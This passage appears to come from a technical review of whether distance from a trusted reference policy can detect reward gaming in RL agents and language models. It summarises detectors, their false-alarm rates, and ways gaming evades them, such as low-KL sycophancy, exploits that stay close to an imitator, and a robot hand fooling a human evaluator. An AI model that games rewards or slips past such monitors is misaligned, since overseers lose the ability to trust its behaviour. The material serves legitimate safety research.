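Another problem is that small networks may avoid gaming only because they can't find the exploit. Pan and colleagues treat network size as one source of optimisation power, along with training time, action precision and observation quality. In an Atari game, longer training eventually lowered the true reward while the proxy reward rose. In a traffic simulation, finer control over acceleration lowered the true reward while the proxy reward stayed about the same. So a small network that passed its check might start gaming if the developers trained it for longer or gave it more precise controls.

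Freezing the network prevents this, but it was still trained on the same flawed proxy reward as the candidates. Once a candidate has stopped on the ramp, the detector compares its actions with what the trusted network would do there. A network trained to maximise average speed may not have learned to pull out again, so its actions might match the candidate's. A model of human driving would probably be more useful.

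The trusted policy may also be gaming already. In the version of the glucose task that Pan and colleagues studied, the true reward fell gradually as networks grew. There may be no size at which gaming clearly begins, and a smaller network might just game less than a larger one. Similarly, a company that uses its current recommender system as the trusted policy may be comparing new versions with one that it tuned to maximise clicks.

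A poor trusted policy can make the detector rate an acceptable candidate as far more suspicious than a gaming one. In an invented epidemic example, suppose the trusted policy is already too strict and raises, lowers or keeps the restrictions with probabilities $(0.6, 0.1, 0.3)$. A gaming candidate has probabilities $(0.7, 0.1, 0.2)$ and an acceptable one has $(0.2, 0.2, 0.6)$. The squared Hellinger distance from the trusted policy is 0.007 for the gaming candidate and 0.088 for the acceptable one.

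### When the trusted policy is an imitation

The trusted policy's answers in unfamiliar states are guesses, and a candidate trained to stay close to it can exploit them. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that limiting a policy's KL divergence from an imitation of trusted people during training can fail to prevent misbehavior, even if those people would never misbehave.

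The imitator in their theory is Bayesian. It assigns weights to many hypotheses about how people choose their actions, updates the weights as it observes people, and predicts with the weighted average. In familiar situations, observations have ruled out most wrong hypotheses. In a new situation, hypotheses that have made the same predictions so far can make different ones, and the imitator has no evidence to choose between them. It therefore has to give some probability to actions that people would never take.

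Suppose the lights on a ramp fail for the first time. The imitator gives 1% weight to the hypothesis that people would now stop and stay put indefinitely. For simplicity, suppose its other hypotheses predict staying and moving with equal probability at each step. A candidate that always stays put looks only mildly unusual at first, because the imitator gives staying a probability of 50.5%. The longer the car stays put, the more weight the imitator gives the hypothesis that predicted it. After ten steps, it gives staying put a probability of about 96%.

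The total KL divergence from candidate to imitator cannot exceed $-\ln 0.01$, or about 4.6 nats, however long the car stays there. Over 1,000 steps, the mean is at most 0.0046 nats per step, and it keeps shrinking as the bad behaviour continues. The range could still detect this candidate, because the squared Hellinger distance is 0.29 at the first step, but only if a comparison falls within the first few steps. The effect also requires an imitator that takes the history into account, since a network that receives only the current traffic wouldn't adapt.

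The weight of 1% is invented, but Cohen and colleagues argue that such hypotheses should get non-negligible weight. Their imitator halves a hypothesis's initial weight for each extra bit of program, so simpler hypotheses start with more. Any ordinary hypothesis about people can be turned into one of these by adding a clause under which they start maximising the reward after some event that has never happened before. The clause can be short, because it mainly has to describe the event, the reward and a search for high-scoring actions.

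If the clause takes $\Delta$ bits, the modified hypothesis has at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the weight of the original. The two hypotheses make identical predictions until the event happens, so earlier observations don't change their relative weights. A policy that nearly maximises the reward after the event therefore diverges from the imitator by at most about $\Delta$ bits in total.

More observations of people help surprisingly little, because this bound doesn't depend on the number of observations. As observations accumulate, the simplest events happen, so the next unprecedented event takes more bits to describe. But Cohen and colleagues prove that the number of bits needed to describe the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous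 datasets.

They also show that a candidate policy's small KL divergence from an imitator doesn't guarantee a small one from the trusted people, even when the people's own divergence from the imitator is small. Suppose the people never take some action, but the imitator takes it 0.5% of the time and the candidate matches the imitator exactly. The candidate's divergence from the imitator is zero and the people's is tiny, but the candidate's divergence from the people is infinite.

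Switching to a bounded measure doesn't solve the problem, because rare actions barely change such a measure, however disastrous they are. Cohen and colleagues argue that limiting total variation works even worse than limiting the KL divergence. If total variation over whole runs were limited to 1%, a policy could still do something in 1% of its runs that the trusted people never do, even if the trusted policy imitated those people perfectly.

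The argument concerns an ideal imitator that nobody can build, because it considers every computable hypothesis. The theorem shows that a high-scoring policy exists near this imitator, but not that training would find that policy or that it would be harmful. To argue that it would be harmful, Cohen and colleagues rely on earlier arguments that policies with nearly maximal reward tend to be dangerous when the reward is imperfect.

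Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument by training a language model, Mixtral-8x7B, with reinforcement learning while keeping it close to its original version. The original model did not assign very low probability to simple behaviours, and the trained policy exploited this. They described the result as bad but not catastrophic, and considered the systems of 2024 too weak to show the predicted failure precisely.

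Their proposed remedy is an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain. In theory this avoids the problem, but the ideal version is again impossible to compute, and they had no way to test it. One could apply the idea to a detector by training several trusted policies on the same recordings and sending a person the states where they disagree. This wouldn't catch cases where they all make the same wrong guess.

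### Correcting the reward instead

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* argues that when the trusted policy is weak, a strong penalty for distance from it keeps the new policy's performance close to that of the weak one, while a mild penalty still allows reward gaming. In the paper's tests, replacing the trusted policy with the newest policy after each round didn't substantially improve the results.

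The paper's own method, Preference-Based Reward Repair, changes the reward and doesn't penalise distance at all:

1. Train a policy on the current reward, which at first is just the proxy.
2. Record rollouts of that policy and of the trusted one.
3. Ask which rollout is better in each pair, with one rollout from each policy.
4. Learn a correction $g$ from the answers, use the proxy plus $g$ as the new reward, and repeat.

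The method discourages corrections to rollouts that the proxy already ranked correctly. Where the proxy ranked a pair wrongly, the method favours lowering the reward of the worse rollout over raising that of the better one. In the grid world, an early comparison might be between a policy that stands in the sprinkler and the trusted policy, which waters three tomatoes. Lowering the reward for standing in the sprinkler leaves the new policy free to water all the tomatoes. When the researchers removed both restrictions, the new policy learned to overvalue the trusted policy's three tomatoes and ignored others.

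Policies retrained on the repaired rewards outperformed the trusted policy in all four test environments (traffic, the epidemic, glucose control and the grid world). The contrast with distance penalties is clearest in the epidemic task, where the paper uses the same trusted policy as Laidlaw and colleagues. Laidlaw and colleagues' best penalty closed only about a fifth of the gap between the trusted policy and one trained on the true reward, while policies retrained on the repaired reward nearly closed it.

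The results were largely unchanged when the researchers replaced the trusted policy with a randomly initialised network. They argue that repair depends on whether the comparison policy covers useful states and actions, not on whether it performs well. Repair needs the policy only as a contrast, since the answers in step 3 indicate which behaviour is better. A distance detector couldn't use a random policy, because almost any competent candidate would look anomalous next to it.

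A poor trusted policy weakens the method's guarantee. The paper proves that once the trained policy stops changing, it is at least as good as the trusted one, assuming noiseless answers and a comparison of every possible pair of rollouts. If the trusted policy is random, this guarantees only that the trained policy is no worse than random.

Those answers are also a form of access to the true reward, and the method needs many of them. Each round used 361 comparisons in the traffic task and 6,241 in the epidemic task. The experiments simulated the answers from the true reward, with some random errors, instead of asking people. Doubling the noise made the results worse in the grid world. With the doubled noise, a pair that had been labelled correctly 90% of the time would be labelled correctly only 75% of the time. Real reviewers might also all miss the same problem, such as the few cars stuck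 on a ramp.

A developer who can collect reliable comparisons of rollouts may not need a distance detector. If reviewers consistently prefer the trusted policy's rollouts to those of a candidate with a higher proxy reward, their preference is more direct evidence of gaming than any distance between the two policies.

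## Can distance tell gaming apart from harmless or better novelty?

Distance measures how much a candidate differs from the trusted policy, not whether the difference is good or bad, so a candidate that has found an exploit can get the same score as one that has found a better way to do the task. A harmless difference in style can score higher than an exploit, which may be why one detector did slightly worse than chance on the epidemic task.

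*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of each kind of surprise. In a Lego task, the designers wanted a robot to stack a red block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The robot flipped the red block over, which raised the bottom face without stacking anything. In the other example, the Go program AlphaGo played Move 37 in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol. The move surprised human experts but was pivotal in the game.

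Krakovna and colleagues place these solutions on a spectrum and write that they have no objective way to distinguish between them. The solutions differ in how well the reward captures what the designers want. AlphaGo's designers wanted it to win, so they welcomed an unusual way of winning. If the Lego designers had only wanted access to the underside of the red block, flipping it would have been a clever shortcut. The robot's behaviour would be the same in both cases, so measuring behaviour alone cannot show whether it is gaming.

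### Policies with the same goal also disagree

Two policies trained on the same reward can still differ a lot. In *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Gajcin, Nair and colleagues (2021) trained policies to merge into a lane that already has another car in it. One policy was safety-oriented and merged behind that car. The others learned from rewards that put more or less weight on progress, with two separately trained policies for each weight. The table shows the number of disagreements, or states where two policies chose different actions, over 1,000 episodes.

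| Weight on progress | Two policies with the same reward | One of them against the safety-oriented policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,910 | 1,490 |
| 2 | 2,000 | 2,779 |
| 3 | 1,843 | 2,464 |
| 4 | 2,000 | 2,756 |

At a weight of 1, the policy also merged behind the other car, but it disagreed with its twin almost twice as often as with the safety-oriented policy. At higher weights, the policies sped up and merged in front. A threshold low enough to catch that change of strategy would also flag the twins at a weight of 1, even though they had the same goal.

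These are counts of differing actions, not divergences, and they come from one small task. The round numbers suggest that the same two disagreements recurred in every episode, so 1,000 episodes may provide little more information than a few.

### Can any penalty weight favour the better policy?

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, tested whether a distance penalty could pick out a better policy from a gaming one. They used four grid worlds:

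- In Box Moving, the agent should push a box upwards, but a cell at the bottom pays a spurious bonus.
- In Absent Supervisor, the shortest path crosses a forbidden cell, and the proxy reward includes the penalty only when a supervisor is present.
- In Tomato Watering, stepping on a bucket makes everything look like watered tomatoes.
- In Rocks and Diamonds, a switch changes the proxy reward for a rock from −1 to +10 per step, while a diamond still pays +1.

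Leike, Martic and colleagues introduced Absent Supervisor and Tomato Watering in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017). Each world has a performance function that the agent can't observe, which serves as the true reward.

Opryshko and colleagues trained three policies for each world and each of ten random seeds. The trusted policy learned in a version of the world without the exploit and then stopped learning. The gaming policy went on to learn from the proxy reward in the full version, and the third policy learned from the true reward. The researchers then scored each policy by its proxy reward minus $\lambda$ times its occupancy distance from the trusted policy, and checked whether any positive weight $\lambda$ would rank the true-reward policy first.

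Let $g_{\text{true}}$ and $g_{\text{game}}$ be the gains in proxy reward of the true-reward policy and the gaming policy over the trusted one, and let $D_{\text{true}}$ and $D_{\text{game}}$ be their distances from it. The trusted policy has a gain and a distance of zero, so the true-reward policy beats it if

$$\lambda < \frac{g_{\text{true}}}{D_{\text{true}}}.$$

To beat the gaming policy as well, it needs

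$$\lambda\,(D_{\text{game}} - D_{\text{true}}) > g_{\text{game}} - g_{\text{true}}.$$

The gaming policy normally has the higher proxy reward, so the right-hand side is positive. If the gaming policy is no further away than the true-reward policy, no positive weight works. If it is further away, $\lambda$ must be *above* $(g_{\text{game}} - g_{\text{true}})/(D_{\text{game}} - D_{\text{true}})$. A weight can meet both conditions only if

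$$\frac{g_{\text{true}}}{D_{\text{true}}} > \frac{g_{\text{game}}}{D_{\text{game}}}.$$

The true-reward policy must gain more proxy reward per unit of distance than the gaming policy does. The table shows the percentage of seeds for which a suitable weight existed.

| World | Softmax, either distance | Epsilon-greedy, $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ distance | Epsilon-greedy, KL distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box Moving | 0% | 60% | 40% |
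| Absent Supervisor | 100% | 40% | 50% |
| Tomato Watering | 0% | 30% | 0% |
| Rocks and Diamonds | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The trained networks estimate the value of each action instead of giving probabilities, so the table covers two kinds of policy built from those values. A *softmax* policy gives higher-valued actions higher probabilities, while an *epsilon-greedy* policy takes the highest-valued action except for a small share of random choices, here 5%. The results depend heavily on which kind of policy is used. In Box Moving, switching between them changed the result for the same networks from 0% to 60%.

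These failures can occur even when the distances differ. Suppose the true-reward policy has a proxy gain of 4 at a distance of 2, and the gaming policy has a gain of 10 at a distance of 6. Any weight between 1.5 and 2 then works. If the gaming policy's gain is 20 instead, no weight works. The distances haven't changed, so a detector based on distance alone would still give the gaming policy three times the suspicion score. This may be what happened in Rocks and Diamonds, where the exploit gives ten times as much reward per step as a diamond. Opryshko and colleagues report the share of seeds but not the distances, so we can't tell whether equal distances or the exploit's larger gain caused the failures.

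The result is more worrying for an alarm based on the occupancy guarantee, which clears candidates whose proxy gain is large relative to their distance, the same ratio as above. When no penalty weight works, any threshold that clears the true-reward policy also clears the gaming policy. A threshold based on the correct correlation would reject both, so the guarantee still holds, but the alarm would block the improvement offered by the true-reward policy.

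The test also compares only three finished policies. A penalty used during training could produce a fourth policy better than the trusted one, even if the true-reward policy never ranks first. Laidlaw and colleagues obtained such policies by training with an occupancy penalty.

### Judging an experience by what it would teach

Opryshko and colleagues propose Modification-Considering Value Learning (MCVL), which doesn't need a trusted policy. It checks individual experiences during training, each consisting of a state, the action taken there, the reward and the next state. Before training on the proxy in the full environment, the system learns two functions from a set of experiences that contains no exploits. The reward model $\hat{R}$ predicts the immediate reward, and the value function $\hat{Q}$ predicts the total reward from a given state and action onwards.

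When a new experience arrives, the procedure is:

1. Compare its reward with the reward model's prediction. If they nearly agree, keep the experience without further checks.
2. Otherwise, make two copies of the current networks. Train one with the new experience and one without it, for the same number of updates (5,000 in a typical grid world).
3. Run both resulting policies for $n$ steps from the same starting states, and score each run with the current reward model and value function, which stay fixed during the comparison:

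$$\hat{G} = \sum_{t=0}^{n-1} \gamma^t \hat{R}(s_t, a_t) + \gamma^n \hat{Q}(s_n, a_n).$$

4. Keep the experience if the policy trained with it scores at least as well on average. Otherwise, discard it and restart the episode.

The long forecast is necessary because a single update barely changes the policy. By the time the behaviour changes visibly, the value function already assigns the exploit a high value. When Opryshko and colleagues compared policies after every update instead, the method didn't reliably prevent gaming.

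Unlike a distance, the scores distinguish better behaviour from worse, so a large change is acceptable if it does well by the standards learned from exploit-free data. Opryshko and colleagues tested this with a version of Box Moving in which the surprising bonus was at the top and didn't interfere with moving the box up. MCVL kept every experience and learned the best policy.

The experiments tested MCVL in the four grid worlds and in three simulated robot tasks with added exploits. In one, a robot arm could earn a bonus of 50 by holding its tip in a small region for 15 steps. Ordinary training on the proxy reward led to gaming, while MCVL's true performance was comparable to that of training on the true reward in all seven tasks.

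They also prove that if the score is always within $\varepsilon$ of the true expected reward, the method rejects any experience that would lower the true reward by more than $2\varepsilon$ and never rejects one that would raise it by more than $2\varepsilon$. But $\varepsilon$ has to cover the reward model's errors in states with exploits, and those states are deliberately excluded from the initial data.

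Much of MCVL's success seems to come from the exploit-free data. When Opryshko and colleagues froze the reward model after the initial training and let the policy learn from its predictions, with no checks on new experiences, true performance matched true-reward training in five of the seven tasks. The checks did matter in Absent Supervisor, where true performance collapsed without them. In Tomato Watering, MCVL worked only with substantial help from the researchers, who gave it a model of the world that the bucket couldn't distort.

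For the grid worlds, the exploit-free data came from versions with the exploit removed, so the designers had to know about the exploit in advance. For the robots, random behaviour was enough because it rarely triggers the exploits. The checks made robot training 1.8 to 4.2 times slower. They also became less reliable when the full environment looked less like the initial one, even when the only change was having ten supervisors instead of one.

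A more basic limitation is that MCVL can't reject an exploit that its reward model already scores highly. Opryshko and colleagues give the example of a boat-racing game where the agent circles to collect bonuses instead of finishing the race. The car parked on the on-ramp is probably a similar case. A reward model trained on average speed would score fast motorway traffic highly, whatever happened to the people on the ramp. The model might predict the reward so well that the check in step 2 never ran.

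### When gaming is rare, most alarms are false

Suppose 5% of the policies a developer checks are gaming, and a detector catches 80% of those while wrongly flagging 20% of acceptable policies. Among 1,000 policies, the detector flags 40 of the 50 that are gaming and 190 of the 950 that are acceptable. Only 40 of the 230 flagged policies, or about 17%, are gaming.

In general, if a share $p$ of policies is gaming, the detector has recall $r$ and it flags a share $f$ of acceptable policies, then

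$$\text{precision} = \frac{pr}{pr + (1-p)f}.$$

The same detector has a precision of 80% when half the policies are gaming, as in Polynomaly, but only 4% when 1% are gaming. If 5% were gaming, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 20% to about 4% for half the alarms to be right.

The detector that Akter and colleagues tested had a precision of 78.4% on a set of runs of which 21.3% were gaming. Its precision and recall imply a false-alarm rate of about 6%. If only 5% of runs were gaming, and recall and the false-alarm rate stayed the same, precision would be about 41%, even though this detector had access to the true objective.

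A precision of 17% can still be useful. The developer can find 40 of the 50 gaming policies by reviewing 230 policies instead of 1,000, and an unflagged policy has only a 1.3% chance of gaming. But the false alarms will tend to include the best acceptable policies, because large improvements on the trusted policy require large changes in behaviour. A developer who discards every flagged policy without review will therefore tend to lose them.

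### Adding a second signal

A second test could remove many of the false alarms. If it had the same error rates as the first and its errors were independent, 32 of the 40 flagged gaming policies and 38 of the 190 flagged acceptable ones would fail both tests. Precision would rise to 46%, but recall would fall to 64%. Another measure of distance wouldn't achieve this, because it would tend to make the same mistakes.

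An alarm could require both a large distance and a large gain in proxy reward. It would ignore policies that are merely different or incompetent, but it would still flag genuine improvements, since these usually raise the proxy reward too. This combination is so far only a proposal. Some evidence suggests that surprising rewards are not a reliable signal on their own. In the Box Moving environment, Opryshko and colleagues tried discarding every experience whose reward differed enough from the prediction. The policy failed to reach the best performance because the rule also discarded useful experiences.

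Combining several signals helped in the tests by Akter and colleagues. Their combination of six specialised detectors had an AUROC of about 81% on their labelled runs, compared with 67% to 71% for three general-purpose anomaly detectors. However, they removed the six detectors only one at a time, so the results don't show how well the combination would do without both detectors that use the true objective.

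Another option is to show a person the states where the policies differ. Amitai and Amir (2021), in *I Don't Think So*, built a tool that runs one policy until the other would act differently, then runs each separately for several steps. It shows the most important disagreements as short videos. In a study with 74 participants and three policies for the video game Frogger, people who saw these videos picked the better policy significantly more often than people who saw separate highlights of each policy.

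Neither of their studies included a gaming policy, but the second is closer to the problem of gaming because its 45 participants had to work out which traits different highway-driving policies had learned to favour. The new videos did significantly better in one comparison, mostly because the ordinary highlights happened to be misleading there.

The way the tool chose disagreements for these studies might also hide gaming. For each outcome, it adds the two policies' ratings of how good that outcome is, then ranks the disagreement by the difference between the two totals. Suppose the candidate rates being parked on the ramp at 0.9 and having merged at 0.3, while the trusted policy rates them at 0.3 and 0.9. Both outcomes total 1.2, so the tool would treat the disagreement as unimportant. Ranking by how much the policies' ratings conflict might detect gaming better, but that is untested. People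 can also miss gaming when they are shown it. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that learned to hover between the camera and an object, which fooled the human evaluator into thinking it was grasping the object.

Gajcin and colleagues tested an automatic filter for disagreements that come from different goals. It keeps a disagreement only if both policies are confident in their choices, rate the current state similarly, and give similar ratings to the states they each reach ten steps later. The filter kept no disagreements between policies with the same reward and none with a half-trained policy. In comparisons with the safety-oriented policy, it kept 0, 182, 216 and 927 disagreements as the weight on progress rose from 1 to 4. The filter identifies different goals much better than the raw counts do, but a different goal isn't necessarily a worse one. It might also discard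 a very high-reward exploit, because if the candidate rated its outcome much higher than the trusted policy rated its own, the filter would attribute the disagreement to a difference in ability.

A developer could also use several trusted policies, measure the distances between them to estimate how much acceptable policies normally differ, and flag only candidates that are unusually far from all of them. This should reduce false alarms about driving style, but a new and better method would still be far from every trusted policy. Using several trusted policies to detect reward gaming is also only a proposal. The developer would have to check each one against the true reward, and a more varied trusted set makes it easier for a gaming policy to be close to one of its members.

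## Does distance from a reference model reveal gaming in language models?

Developers of language models already measure distance from a trusted policy, because the usual KL penalty compares the model in training with its starting point, a model trained to imitate example answers. Obtaining this divergence takes almost no extra computation, but it is a weak sign of reward gaming because it also rises with useful training, and some exploits hardly change it. Two recent methods still compare against the starting model but use more than the total divergence, and they have had some success with known kinds of gaming.

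### How the set-up carries over

The trusted policy is the *reference model*, which is the language model as it was before reinforcement learning. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next *token*, a word or part of a word. One can also treat the whole answer as a single action. Both views give the same total, because the divergence between whole answers is the sum of the divergences at each token, averaged over answers that the trained model writes:

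$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi} \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big).$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $y_{<t}$ is the answer before token $t$. As in Polynomaly, the candidate produces the states and the trusted policy only supplies probabilities.

The proxy reward $r$ often comes from a *reward model*, a network trained on people's judgements of answers. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey of the field, give the usual training objective as

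$$\mathbb{E}[r(x, y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

A model must move some distance from the reference to improve on it. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) studies a simplified setting where the true rewards of possible answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. It shows that, for a divergence of $K$ nats, the gain in average true reward is at most $K/t + t\sigma^2/2$ for every positive $t$. The smallest of these bounds is $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. Improving by one standard deviation therefore requires at least 0.5 nats per answer, and improving by two requires at least 2 nats.

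The same inequality limits losses, so a small enough divergence guarantees a small loss here, unlike with heavy-tailed rewards. But to rule out losses above 0.1 standard deviations, a detector would need a threshold of 0.005 nats per answer. It would also flag every model that improved by more than 0.1 standard deviations.

### The true reward rises, then falls

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how the true reward changes as a model moves away from its reference. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as a stand-in for the true reward. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models on these labels to use as proxies.

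The researchers optimised GPT-3 models against the proxies in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, mostly without a KL penalty. The other was *best-of-n sampling*, which draws $n$ answers from the reference model and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, these formulas fitted the change in true reward:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b \ln d).$$

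The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. Both curves rise to a peak and then fall. For best-of-n, Gao and colleagues chose the formula from data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it correctly predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

If gaming means doing worse than the trusted policy, here the reference model, then it starts after the peak in true reward. According to the formulas, the true reward falls back to the reference model's level at four times the peak's KL for best-of-n, and at about 7.4 times for reinforcement learning. Between the peak and that point, more optimization makes the model worse, but it is still better than the reference model.

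Best-of-n and reinforcement learning also produce the same effect at very different KL divergences. Best-of-n has a divergence of $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, which is 5.9 nats for 1,000 answers and only 10.0 for 60,000. In reinforcement learning without a penalty, KL grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps, and both the improvement and the decline occur over a much larger range of KL. The same divergence can therefore be past the peak for best-of-n and well before it for reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL should not be used to compare the amount of optimisation across methods.

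KL is more informative within one method. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peaks at almost the same KL. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, the true reward has at most one turning point as best-of-n and similar sampling methods move away from the reference. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. That study used win rate, as judged by GPT-4, as a stand-in for the true reward.

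A KL threshold set at the peak for one reward model may not suit another, because the peak also moves with the reward model's quality, which depends on how much data it learned from. In the theory of Aouad and colleagues, the useful KL budget grows with the logarithm of the number of human comparisons. Their upper and lower bounds imply that doubling the data adds between 0.35 and 0.69 nats to the budget, so 500 times as much data adds between 3.1 and 6.2 nats.

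They tested a related prediction with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward and proxies trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. As predicted, the height of the peak grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, that formula explained 99.2% of the variation, although a plain logarithm explained 99.0%. This supports the idea that more data allows more optimisation, but it doesn't directly test the KL budget.

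In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty didn't make a given distance from the reference model safer. The true reward depended only on that distance, so the penalty worked like stopping training early. They warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings, and Laidlaw and colleagues later got somewhat more reliable results with a chi-squared penalty.

### A cheap exploit in a long answer

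A more basic objection, from Wang and colleagues, is that KL adds up changes in token probabilities regardless of what they mean, so a model can adopt a flattering tone while increasing KL only slightly.

A small invented example shows how little. Suppose users state a claim and ask whether it is right, and in one prompt out of ten the claim is wrong. In those cases, the reference model says "Yes" 20% of the time and "No" otherwise, while the trained model says "Yes" 95% of the time. The divergence at that token is

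$$0.95 \ln \frac{0.95}{0.20} + 0.05 \ln \frac{0.05}{0.80} \approx 1.34 \text{ nats}.$$

Once the answer begins with "Yes", the reference model would probably also generate a defense of the claim, so the later tokens add almost nothing to the measured distance, much as with the car parked on the ramp.

Two other changes provide a comparison. In one, the trained model chooses one of two interchangeable words 60% of the time instead of 50%, at 100 places in each answer. In the other, it always inserts a strange phrase that the reference model would use once in a million answers.

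| Change | KL where it happens | Average KL per answer |
|---|---|---|
| agrees with mistaken users | 1.34 | 0.13 |
| prefers one of two synonyms | 0.02 | 2.0 |
| always inserts a one-in-a-million phrase | 13.8 | 13.8 |

The harmless change in wording produces 15 times as much total divergence as the flattery. A threshold of 0.13 nats would catch the flattery, but in the normal-reward setting it would also flag every model whose true reward had improved by more than about half a standard deviation.

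The objection therefore holds for flattery, but not for every exploit. KL is very sensitive to text that the reference model would hardly ever write, and much less sensitive to training that strengthens bad behavior the reference model already shows.

The objection also concerns the total divergence. The divergence at the decisive token is 67 times as large as at one of the synonyms, so a detector that recorded the largest value in each answer could find that token, much as the range did well on the epidemic task. But a harmless new habit, such as opening every answer with a heading, would also produce large values at a few tokens, so this detector would probably raise many false alarms.

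### Looking for outlying answers

In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) keep the reference model but compare its answers with the trained model's using a reward model's *representations*, the lists of numbers it converts answers into before scoring them. Their reward model, InfoRM, learns representations that predict human preferences while keeping as little other information about the text as possible. Replacing words with synonyms should therefore barely change an answer's representation, while edits that matter to the reward should change it more.

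The detector works like this:

1. Collect answers from the reference model and compute the mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of their representations.
2. For each answer from the trained model, with representation $s$, compute the *Mahalanobis distance*
$$D = \sqrt{(s - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (s - \mu)}.$$
3. Calculate the probability that an answer from the reference model would be at least this far from the mean, assuming that the representations follow a normal distribution.
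4. Flag the answer if this probability is below a threshold such as 1%.

The Mahalanobis distance accounts for how much the reference answers vary in each direction. Suppose they have a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 1 in another, with no correlation between the two. An answer 10 units from the mean in the first direction has a distance of 1, which is ordinary. An answer 5 units from the mean in the second has a distance of 5, and fewer than one reference answer in 100,000 would be that far out.

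Miao and colleagues tested whether distance reveals gaming on four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and on 15 datasets. GPT-4 labelled answers as gaming if they showed known symptoms, such as excessive caution, irrelevance or repetition. These answers were consistently much further from the reference answers than the trained model's normal answers were. The share of flagged answers stayed low early in training, then rose sharply as outliers appeared. The separation depended on InfoRM's representation, and the researchers did not see it in standard reward models. In a comparison on one model and dataset, Euclidean and cosine distances did not separate the groups clearly either.

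Mahalanobis distance seems less likely than KL to flag improvement as gaming. The researchers trained some models with a penalty on Mahalanobis distance and others with a KL penalty. Both used InfoRM's reward, and GPT-4 judged the comparisons. On helpfulness prompts, the Mahalanobis versions won 51% to 62% of comparisons across the four language models. On harmlessness prompts the results were closer, and the Mahalanobis versions won 30% to 33% and lost 24% to 28%. The KL penalty apparently held back useful changes that the Mahalanobis penalty allowed.

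But GPT-4 looked for conspicuous symptoms, such as rambling or irrelevant answers, so it is less surprising that these are outliers. The flattery example would probably be harder. The reference model already agrees with 20% of mistaken users, so an answer that agrees is not unusual for it. Training changes how often the model gives such answers, and a test that examines each answer separately can't detect that change.

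False alarms are again a problem when gaming is rare, because a 1% threshold is set to flag about 1% of the reference model's own answers.

### Inferring the reward behind the change

The ratio between the two models' probabilities shows whether an answer became more or less common. In the flattery example, $\ln(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is 1.56 for "Yes" and −2.77 for "No". KL averages this log ratio over the trained model's answers, so it doesn't show which answers became more common.

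Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, try to recover that information by asking what reward would explain the change. If training fully optimised the objective with the KL penalty, then

$$r(x, y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + c(x),$$

where $c(x)$ depends only on the prompt. In the example, the inferred reward for agreeing with a mistaken user is higher than the reward for correcting them by $4.33\beta$. This gap is the same whether such users are common or rare.

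The method estimates the ratio from samples. For each prompt, a network receives one answer from the trained model and several from the reference model, and learns to give the trained model's answer the highest score. With enough data, the score approaches the log ratio plus a constant that depends on the prompt. Laidlaw and colleagues estimated occupancy distance with a discriminator that works similarly.

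A single score still doesn't show which behaviour earned the reward. Another network, called a *sparse autoencoder*, therefore splits the score into contributions from many features, only a few of which are active in any one answer. People can interpret a feature by reading the answers that activate it most strongly.

To decide which features indicate gaming, Beigi and colleagues use a small set of answers already known to game the reward. They select features that raise the inferred reward on those answers, with an average contribution more than two standard deviations above normal.

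They tested IR³ on three known problems: artificial over-optimisation of a proxy, needlessly long answers and excessive refusals. The inferred reward correlated with the actual one at 0.89 or higher. New models trained on the inferred reward were nearly indistinguishable from the originals, winning 48% to 52% of their comparisons. The selected features detected gaming answers with a precision above 90% and an AUROC of 86% to 91%, compared with 58% to 79% for thresholds on proxies.

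These figures are much better than most of Polynomaly's, but the detector needs examples of the gaming it is meant to detect. Without examples, a developer could still read the features that training rewarded, which would be more useful than a single KL value, but someone would have to judge which of those features were undesirable. The equation also assumes that training reached its optimum, and different rewards can explain the same behaviour, so the inferred reward may not match the one the developers used.

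### Starting from trusted examples

Another approach replaces the trusted policy with examples of trusted behaviour by the model itself. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained models to answer questions in two ways. The models answered as well as they could when the prompt contained a name from one group, which included "Alice", and used an unreliable rule of thumb when the name came from the other group, which included "Bob".

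The detectors learned what the model's internal activations look like on easy questions with Alice-like names. They then had to detect Bob-like behaviour on harder questions with new names. One of the detectors used the same Mahalanobis distance as InfoRM, but on the language model's own activations.

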